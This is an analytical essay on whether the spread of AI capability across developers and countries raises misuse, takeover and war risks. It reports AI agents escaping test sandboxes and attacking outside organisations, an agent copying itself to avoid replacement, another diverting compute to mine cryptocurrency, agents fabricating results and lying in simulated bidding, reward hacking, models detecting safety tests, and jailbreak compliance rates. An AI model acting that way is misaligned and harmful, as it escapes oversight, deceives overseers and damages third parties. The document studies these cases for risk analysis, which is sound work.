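One concern about Chinese models is that they refuse dangerous requests less often. In a 2025 CAISI evaluation that combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The difference is too large to be an accident of how the requests were worded, and the American models' results show that better resistance to this technique was technically possible.

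Later Chinese models have done better in some respects. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models, although it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did and helped develop attacks on software. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the ones that Irregular tried. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals.

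A model's refusal rate matters much less once anyone can download and retrain the model. Even a 100% refusal rate would not stop a skilled attacker from retraining it, though it would stop some people who lack the patience or knowledge to do that. The comparison of 94% with 8% is therefore most relevant to casual misuse and to models that people use through a company's website. For capable groups, whether the developer publishes the weights matters more than how well it trained the model to refuse.

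### The uncertain case of biology

A biological attack could kill far more people than the cyber attacks of 2026, but there is little evidence that AI helps ordinary people carry one out. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks modelled on work with viruses. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

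These percentages correspond to four and five people, so the small difference between them means nothing by itself. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a nine-point decrease in the completion rate to a six-point increase, so the trial cannot rule out a near doubling of the rate. The result is evidence against the idea that the models of the time turned most novices into competent virologists.

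The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably stronger. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more because they can recognise a useful answer and already know how to work in a laboratory. Completing the tasks falls far short of carrying out an attack, which would require other skills and materials.

Toner wrote in April 2025 that the adaptation buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's judgement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. The trial suggests that success in a company's written tests does not translate directly into success in the laboratory, so defenders may have had more time than those tests implied. Defenders can also act on the physical steps that a model cannot perform. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and the screening of DNA orders,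 which would still obstruct an attacker after the knowledge had spread everywhere.

The trial bears on *p* in the opening formula, the chance that a holder causes harm, rather than on the number of holders. Giving a model to a million novices adds little biological risk if it barely improves their chance of success. Releasing a later model that greatly improves that chance would be far more dangerous, even if the same number of people could download it.

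### Whether the country matters

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, but this association between country and openness is recent and can change, so open release is not a fixed consequence of where AI capability is. Meta, an American company, released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. Three years later, Shen (2026) reported that some analysts expected China to restrict open releases. One of them, Mark Witzke, thought Beijing might decide, as American companies had, that the most capable models were too dangerous to publish.

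Chinese developers began restricting their models in the autumn of 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data and exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version.

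The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but left it able to do most of the tasks. The Indian Express reports that the model still outperformed its predecessor and that nobody had independently verified the scores. Users might restore some of the lost ability by training the model on the missing material. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but not a complete solution.

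Moonshot said it aimed to avoid open releases that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. Given Toner's distinction between targets, this standard has a weakness. Each time a closed American model advances the frontier, the standard allows a more dangerous open-weight model. If the concern is that criminals will be able to disable a power grid, the limit has to be a fixed level of capability, regardless of where the frontier is.

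China's Ministry of Commerce proposed its own rules in October 2026. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and altering malicious software, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. It could also limit the use abroad of large language models that the authorities consider "world-leading". The proposal was still open for public comment, so the final rules may differ. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets, so preventing misuse may not be its only motive.

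An export ban on open-weight models would amount to a ban on publishing them, because a developer cannot let everyone in China download a file and keep it from foreigners. A limit on "world-leading" models has the same problem as Moonshot's standard, since a model that leads the world this year will be ordinary next year. The draft would also do little about attackers inside China, because an export rule would not by itself stop a China-linked group such as Vapor Panda from using a Chinese model.

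Coordinated restrictions on open releases could lengthen the adaptation buffer. If the United States alone prevented open releases, attackers could use Chinese models, which are four to seven months behind the American frontier. If China did the same, the next source might be a developer such as Mistral AI, which trails that frontier by more than a year in general capability, so the buffer could also be more than a year. This estimate assumes that Mistral is no closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability, and that nobody steals or leaks a better model. The restrictions would also deprive defenders and researchers of some useful tools.

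The location of AI developers therefore affects misuse mainly by determining which governments decide what those developers may publish. If developers in three countries all kept their models closed and monitored their users, fewer people would have unrestricted access to a dangerous capability than if a single developer published its model's weights.

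## Testing whether spread makes an AI takeover more likely

Misuse depends on who can obtain a model, but a takeover can begin inside a well-meaning company that never releases its model, if the company loses control of it. Spread might make a takeover more likely by adding developers, each of which could lose control of a system. Some of those developers might be in countries with weak oversight. Spread might also lead to competing AI systems that gradually push people out of decisions without any one system seizing power.

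### More developers, but largely one problem

Developers are unlikely to lose control of their AI systems independently of one another, because they train them in similar ways. If current methods cannot make a very capable system safe, they will probably fail for every developer. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would rise as steeply with the number of developers as it did with the number of independent attackers.

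An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each developer loses control with probability 0.8, and if it is not, with probability 0.02. Once the difficulty is settled, each developer's luck is its own. A lone developer then fails with probability

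0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41,

and the probability that at least one of five developers fails is

0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁵) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.55.

An assessor who knew only that each of the five developers had a 41% chance of failing, and who treated the failures as independent, would put the chance that at least one would fail at 1 − 0.59⁵, or about 93%.

| Developers | If alignment is hard | If it is not | True total | Total if treated as independent |
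|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 96% | 4% | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 10% | 55% | 93% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 18% | 59% | 99% |

In the hard case, a lone developer already fails 80% of the time, so more developers can add at most 20 percentage points. In the easy case, each extra developer adds about two points. Going from one developer to five raises the total by 14 points, but a lone developer's chance of failure is 78 points higher when alignment is hard than when it is easy.

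The same example explains why the second developer adds more risk than the fifth. If the first developer succeeds, alignment is probably not hard. The probability that it is hard falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 17%,

and the second developer's chance of failure falls from 41% to about 15%. By the time four have succeeded, the fifth has only about a 2% chance of failing. This reassurance is worth much less if success can be faked. A system that hid its real goals during testing would look like a success, and four such systems would prove very little.

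The example also counts every failure as a takeover, although other developers might help to contain an escaped system. If they could stop half of these failures, the easy-case risk with five developers would fall from 10% to 5%, which is still more than the 2% for a lone developer. Less help would be available in the hard case, where failure is more likely, because on average fewer than one of the other four developers would have a system under control.

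### What the failures have in common

The best evidence that developers share a problem concerns reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well instead of doing the task properly. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* compares technical papers by Chinese developers with OpenAI's disclosures and finds reward hacking in every model. OpenAI named it as a main reason for its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team had concluded that training a system for a long time towards an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking.

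Chinese and American models also behave alike in some controlled tests. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes an experiment with 11 agents that ran into broken tools and missing files. The researchers, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that both countries' systems sometimes fabricated results or files instead of admitting failure. They distinguish this from ordinary AI errors because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

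Developers may also share blind spots. If several of them relied on a safety test that their models could recognise, they could all wrongly conclude that their systems were safe, because the models might behave well only during the test. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research adapted one of Anthropic's tests, which puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on awareness of being tested, although the results varied sharply between models.

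The correlation is far from perfect, however. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All these developers have access to much the same published research, so the differences suggest that a developer's own choices matter a great deal, at least at current levels of capability.

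A developer can also be strong in one respect and weak in another. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, following them in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. An open-weight model from the American company Nvidia did worst, following them in 94.3% of cases. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot, and one from Nvidia, had some of the worst results for reward hacking. Gray Swan's results therefore differ more between companies, and to some extent between open and closed models, than between the United States and China.

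### Adding a careless developer

If alignment is almost hopeless or almost easy, a developer's care makes little difference. Suppose instead that alignment is difficult but manageable, so that a careful developer has a 5% chance of failing and a careless one has an 80% chance (these numbers are again invented). The risk is then 5% with one careful developer and 23% with five, but 84% if one of the five is careless. In this middle case, the worst developer's standards affect the risk far more than the number of developers does.

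Spreading AI capability across countries could add a careless developer, because no government can set rules for every developer. A lone developer might be equally careless, but when there are several, the cautious ones cannot make up for the careless one, although they might help to contain its system.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of companies' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with an A worth 4 points and a C worth 2.

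| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
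| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Counting Google DeepMind as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. That gap is about one grade, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice as large. Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws in the world, so a country's rules are also an unreliable guide to its companies' practices.

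The existential safety column is the most relevant to takeover, and its grades differ little between countries. The best grade is a D+, and six of the nine companies fail, two of them American. Moving a dangerous project from China to the United States would, at best, replace a developer that has no credible plan for controlling very capable AI with one that has a poor plan.

The index partly measures how much companies disclose, so a company that tests carefully but doesn't disclose it will score badly. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral also objected that the grading method didn't suit its way of developing open models.

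### Published promises and published tests

American developers have published much more than Chinese ones about how they would handle a dangerous system. In January 2025, Singer (2025) saw a surprising consensus on safety among leading developers in both countries, even though their governments had made little progress towards an agreement. Eighteen months later, the Future of Life Institute recorded new or fuller safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It judged that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected China's regulations rather than their own initiative.

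This difference exists partly because the law requires some American companies to publish. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of AI, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer fails to follow its own framework.

Companies may commit to very little in their frameworks, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper described measures against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped", and most companies described research they hoped to do rather than steps they would take. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored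 only 54%.

Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. The commitments have also changed since then. By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger points.

Chinese developers have published few safety test results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The firm found a specific safety result for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

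The 3.6% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it covers five years and hundreds of releases, many of them presumably small models or variants with little power to do harm. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies, whose minor releases may come without tests too. A narrower and more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber attacks, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for at least some of their major models.

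Chinese bodies test AI models, but outsiders learn little from the results. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examined the association that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to the American and British institutes. The association's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. CAICT, a state-linked research academy, does run such tests and covered 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT found serious risks but anonymised most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. As a result, the most detailed public government assessments of Z.ai's and Moonshot's models come from the United States and Britain.

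### Signs of change in China

Chinese companies and officials took loss of control more seriously in public during 2026. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests. In September, DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its training system had tried to get around safeguards and that it had tightened access controls in response. Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said recent escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks".

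New official guidance in China followed the same direction. In May the government called for agents to stay within authorised limits and for systems to block abnormal behaviour. It said products in sensitive fields might face extra tests and recalls. In September, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework listed risks from agents that acquire resources on their own, deceive their evaluators or conceal what they can do.

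SemiAnalysis points out that the framework imposes no binding duties that depend on a model's capability. China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. A developer can lose control of a system before it has any users, so these rules could fail to cover the most dangerous stage.

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute lowered Z.ai's grade from a D to a D- and DeepSeek's from a D to an F between its winter and summer editions, and kept Alibaba's at a D-. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the summer edition doesn't account for Z.ai's delay, DeepSeek's disclosure or the new framework.

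*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, is the fullest recent account from Chinese researchers. It has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. Zeng Yi, who leads a safety institute in Beijing, also sat on the panel that graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute. The report describes loss of control, deception and self-replication as possible threats to humanity's survival, and the conditions that could trigger them as poorly understood. Where harm might be hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keep the ability to shut a system down.

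Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also reviewed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker on technical testing and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This matters for spread because developers can learn from one another's near misses only if they hear about them.

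### The agent incidents of 2026

Every agent known to have broken into an outside organisation without being asked to was an American system. The table lists these incidents and the two closest Chinese cases.

| Developer | Circumstances | What the system reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber test in July | Hugging Face and four other services |
| OpenAI | Breach that Australia announced in September | A government health portal |
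| Anthropic | Cyber tests disclosed in the summer | Three organisations |
| Meta | Cyber test disclosed in August | One company |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3) | Cyber test by an American company, reported in August | The internet, where it attacked nobody |
| Alibaba-linked researchers (ROME) | Agent development, reported in March | A connection to an outside computer, with no sign of a lasting presence there |

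In the OpenAI attack, several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one the company had not released, worked together and gained access to internal data. Digital Trends' *AI models keep escaping their sandboxes, and Kimi K3 is the latest* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the attacks on the four other services.

Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing more than 140,000 cyber evaluations, according to *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Faulty test environments had given the models access to the internet. In one case a model read a real organisation's database and put a malicious package into a public library of Python software, where other programmers could have installed it.

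The Kimi K3 case is harder to classify. Frontier Security, an American company, was testing the model's skill at cyber defence when the model reached the internet and found its answers on a public website. Yaron Singer, the company's chief executive, concluded that the model lacked the internal guardrails of its rivals. AISI, which built the testing software, called the company's claims about that software inaccurate and irresponsible, and blamed the company's configuration. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

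Both could be partly right, because a faulty test environment and a model's tendency to exploit it can contribute to the same escape. But Singer's comparison with other models is weak, because systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also left their test environments that summer and then attacked real targets.

Reuters looked for more cases in over 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with China's AI industry. It found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. It found no evidence that any had independently escaped to the wider internet or avoided being shut down. That finding evidently excludes Kimi K3, whose escape Reuters had reported in August.

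Most of the 20 studies were controlled experiments, and researchers had designed many of them to provoke bad behaviour. At Fudan University in Shanghai, an agent using one of Alibaba's Qwen models learned that it would be replaced and copied itself to another computing environment without being told to. The ROME agent acted outside such an experiment. While researchers were developing it, it diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, also without instructions. Alibaba Cloud's security systems detected the activity and stopped it.

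Not all the agents in these studies belonged to Chinese organisations, and the Kimi K3 test took place at an American organisation. Once a model is open-weight, an escape can begin wherever someone runs it, and oversight in the developer's country may not help.

### Why no Chinese case matches the American ones

Capability may explain most of the difference. Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research called the Chinese cases "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, also thought Chinese developers might have to advance further before they encountered such problems.

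This explanation leads to a rough prediction. Recent estimates put Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, while Chinese officials told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind. If an attack on outside organisations requires a model as good as the best American ones of July 2026, a comparable Chinese incident would first become possible sometime between October 2026 and February 2027, after Reuters had finished its review. If Chinese models pass that level and still cause no incidents, capability will seem a less likely explanation.

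Disclosure could also account for some of the difference. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cyber security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose incidents publicly either, so OpenAI and Anthropic published what had happened largely by choice. Chinese companies face less public pressure to disclose incidents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment acknowledged that nobody outside China knows whether the country has had a case like the attack on Hugging Face.

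If a company's AI agent attacks an outside organisation, the victim may report it even if the company stays silent. The Chinese authorities would find it difficult to silence a foreign victim. But the victim may not realise that the attacker was an AI agent, let alone whose agent it was. In the technical papers that Colville reviewed, Chinese developers admitted that agents had misused network access and sometimes crashed the developers' own infrastructure, but none admitted an incident in someone else's systems.

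Better oversight is also possible, but there is little evidence for it. Alibaba Cloud caught ROME quickly. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, describes China's leading laboratories as tightly governed, but he thinks the country's AI industry needs stronger checks and more safety testing.

Chinese companies may have no known cases because they run fewer dangerous tests. The OpenAI attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic and Meta incidents all began in cyber evaluations, so a company that never ran such an evaluation would not have had these incidents. Anthropic reported three breached organisations in 140,000 evaluations, or about one per 47,000. A developer with the same rate that ran only 10,000 evaluations would have an 81% chance of breaching nobody. Until someone knows how many tests Chinese developers run, the absence of known Chinese cases is weak evidence of good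 control.

Incidents also occurred at the two companies with the highest safety grades. These companies had the most capable systems, tested them heavily and published the results, so their incidents don't mean that careful companies are more dangerous. This is a reason not to rank countries by known incidents, since a country with weaker models and less disclosure would look safer however badly it supervised its developers. The incidents also suggest that, so far, the most serious losses of control have begun at frontier companies rather than at developers that emerged as AI capability spread.

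### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control gradually, through the ordinary use of many competing AI systems. Andrew Critch has described this kind of outcome as multipolar failure, and Jan Kulveit and co-authors have described it as gradual disempowerment.

Suppose several firms let AI agents buy supplies and set prices, while employees check the agents' decisions. Each firm earns a profit of 3% of sales and spends 4% of sales on checking. One firm dismisses its checkers and cuts its prices by 4%. Any rival that matches the new price but keeps its checkers will lose about 1% of sales, so the rivals dismiss theirs too. The agents then deal mostly with other agents, too fast for people to follow.

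The same pressure could affect governments. A ministry that relies on AI advice may find that advice hard to overrule, particularly if its rivals act on such advice within minutes. Eventually people might keep their formal positions but be unable to change the direction of the economy or the state. No AI system would have planned this, and every step might have looked sensible to the person who took it. If people could never reverse this loss of control, it would amount to the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

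The same thing could happen without spread. A single developer could sell the same model to every competing firm, and the firms would have the same reason to dismiss their checkers. But having several developers lets customers switch. If a lone developer built in a requirement for human approval of large payments, its customers would have to accept it. With five developers, customers who dislike the requirement could switch to one that leaves it out.

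A government could pass a law making every firm in its territory restore human checks on its AI agents, but firms abroad could still operate faster and more cheaply without them. A common rule would need an international agreement, so on this argument developers spread across several countries pose more risk than the same number in one country. The argument depends on human checking being expensive. If checking prevents costly mistakes, or if courts hold firms liable for what their agents do, many firms will keep it without any agreement.

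There is little direct evidence on how competition affects groups of agents. Reuters describes a Chinese experiment in which agents bid for customer contracts in a simulated market. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84–88% of sessions, and American models gave similar results. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. This increase was presumably measured more finely than by the share of sessions with a false claim.

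The experiment supports one part of the argument, that competition can teach agents behaviour their owners should not want, but it doesn't show people losing control. The contracts were imaginary, and a real customer who caught an agent lying could refuse to buy from that firm again. The setting is still plausible, since the Chinese government's May 2026 guidance lists bidding and tendering among the possible uses of AI agents.

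The hardest part of the argument to test is whether a gradual loss of control would last. A slow process gives people more warning than a sudden escape, and people have often regulated technologies after the harm became obvious. But a country that tried to reverse course alone might have to accept a weaker economy or army than its rivals. That disadvantage would be greatest if many countries had equally capable AI and none could persuade the others to do the same.

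## Testing whether unequal capability could lead to war

A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it much weaker may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. James Fearon and Robert Powell developed the best-known explanation of why even well-informed governments might fight such a war, although it destroys things that both sides could have shared. They describe a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot credibly promise not to take advantage of its rival later, because nobody could make it keep the promise once it was strong.

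### When no peaceful deal will hold

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but state B is about to deploy an AI system that will cut A's chance to 30% within a year. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, and both value a gain next year 5% less than the same gain today.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Next year, B could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, which is worth 57 in today's terms. B will not settle for less than that, so the most A can get from peace is 100 − 57 = 43. A attacks because 43 is less than 50. B would promise A a larger share to avoid the war, but a year later it would have no reason to keep the promise.

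Powell's condition puts this in general terms. No deal can prevent the war if

δ*W*₁ − *W*₀ > *c*,

where *W*₀ and *W*₁ are what the rising state could expect from a war now and next year, δ is the value today of one unit next year, and *c* is the combined cost of war to both sides. In the example, 57 − 30 = 27, which is more than the combined cost of 20.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning fell by ten percentage points a year for three years, it would end at the same 30%, but the left side of the condition would never exceed 8. Each year there would then be a deal that both sides prefer to war, although they might still fail to agree on it.

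Spreading AI capability more widely can therefore make war less likely. If A could copy enough of B's advance to keep a 45% chance of winning, the left side would be about 13 and a deal would again be possible. But a state that catches up quickly is a rising state, which gives the old leader a reason to attack. Wider spread also creates more pairs of rivals, since two capable states form one pair and five form ten.

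Nuclear weapons affect the expected result of a war far more than the spread of AI capability does. If a war today carried a 20% chance of a nuclear exchange in which each side would lose 500, A's expected result from attacking would fall from 50 to −50, and A would be better off giving up everything in dispute. The same holds if A expects to lose its nuclear deterrent next year, because B can still retaliate today. An all-out preventive war between nuclear powers makes sense only to leaders who see defeat as almost as bad as nuclear war, or who believe they can escape retaliation.

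### Threats to nuclear retaliation

Fearon doubts that AI will let any state escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, as he explains in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most tasks as well as people can, but Fearon uses the term to include both current AI and systems far more capable than people. He argues that to escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of the ones launched in reply.

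A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned the first time, since nobody can rehearse the whole operation. The defender can also add decoys and choose its movements at random, and even a very intelligent system could not predict random choices made in secret.

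If each of 600 warheads had a 99.9% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, an attacker would have only a 55% chance of destroying them all. With 1,000 warheads, the chance would be 37%. The real odds would differ because warheads share launchers and bases, but an attacker still could not tolerate even a small failure rate. These totals are close to China's. *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. China's growing arsenal therefore makes this route to war less plausible, though it may bring other dangers.

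Missile defence faces similar problems. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles by smuggling small bombs into a country or hiding them on the seabed. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Hacking a rival's nuclear command system might disable it for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival recovered. States can also isolate their command systems more strictly from outside networks.

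Fearon argues from physical and practical limits, and no experiment can confirm the argument. It is strongest on the first strike, because a leader could hardly trust an AI's estimate that an untested operation would succeed. It is weaker on the short run, since Fearon accepts that AI could make existing nuclear forces less secure until their owners adapt, and that efforts to adapt could lead to dangerous arms racing. In a crisis, each side might then fear that the other was about to strike first.

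A false belief might also start a war. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state could attack because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps therefore thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed causes disasters because it leads developers to neglect safety and security.

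Their disagreement matters for pacing. A deliberate slowdown would lengthen the uncertain period that Kreps worries about, unless it included enough inspection to reduce the uncertainty. Powell's condition is also a reason not to rely on speed, because a fast race is reassuring only if both sides reach the new capability at about the same time. If one side gets there a year early, the fast race produces the sudden shift in power that makes a deal impossible.

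### Cyber attacks and new weapons

Cyber capability can change hands faster than military hardware, and it already worries people in China. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Anthropic's Mythos model a "cyber nuclear weapon". Anthropic had given more than 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences, but China was not included. Zhou complained that American organisations could search for weaknesses in Chinese systems while China could not examine the model. He wanted a Chinese equivalent as a deterrent.

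Zhou sells security products, so he benefits if customers are afraid. But his complaint shows how an unequal distribution can look from the weaker side, because the same access that helps American defenders could help American attackers. The advantage may be short, since open-weight models have trailed closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, but that is enough time for a leader to carry out damaging attacks.

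AI capability could even make war less likely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that if both sides can penetrate each other's military systems, neither can be sure that its own will work, which makes starting a complicated operation riskier. The dangerous case is when only one state can close the gaps in its own systems and disable its rival's communications. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. Tests on simulated company networks cannot show whether it is, because military networks are often cut off from the internet.

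Faster weapons research is the route least likely to produce a sudden shift. An AI system may design a better drone in a day, but a country still has to build the factories, produce the drones and train its forces to use them. These delays give a rival time to respond. The largest military advantage may therefore go to the country that best reorganises its arms industry, and how well it does so depends as much on its politics as on its AI.

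New weapons can still decide smaller wars. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it, because attacking troops must cross open ground where better sensors can find them. But he also thinks AI-guided targeting could help the first state that has it seize limited territory, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example.

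Fearon does not think that an advantage in AI capability would let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it very dangerous. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares most about the issue can win even if its army is weaker. Unequal AI capability is therefore more likely to affect wars over disputed territory, or wars against countries without nuclear weapons, than a struggle for national survival between the United States and China.

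### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI could attack the AI project instead of the country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. A rival that builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either outcome gives other states a reason to stop the project, so the theory predicts that they will disable it before it succeeds.

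*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals should deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. A state could begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, move on to open cyber attacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The paper recommends that states explain these steps to one another in advance so that a small attack does not lead to a large one. It expects a government crash programme to build superintelligence to end in extreme escalation, even if the builders keep control of the system.

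The proposal could slow AI development without requiring the United States and China to trust each other. *Against racing to AGI* notes that deterrence would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other. Deterrence would also make a large American lead less useful, because China could respond with sabotage.

Whether the threat is credible depends on how an attacker weighs the gain against the risk of a wider war. Let *r* be the probability that the suspected project is truly dangerous, *s* the probability that sabotage stops it, *L* the loss this would prevent, *e* the probability of escalation and *E* the cost of escalation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

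*r* × *s* × *L* > *e* × *E*.

If *L* is 30, *E* is 200 and *s* is 50%, an attacker that is certain the project is dangerous will accept a risk of escalation of up to 7.5%. If its suspicions are correct only a third of the time, it will accept at most 2.5%. Poor intelligence therefore makes deterrence less credible, and also means some attacks will hit harmless projects.

Detection is difficult because the same data centre can serve customers, do scientific research or train a dangerous system. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that telling civilian and military AI apart would require inspections intrusive enough to reveal economic and military secrets. Unlike a nuclear test, which is visible to the world, a strong model can stay inside a company for months.

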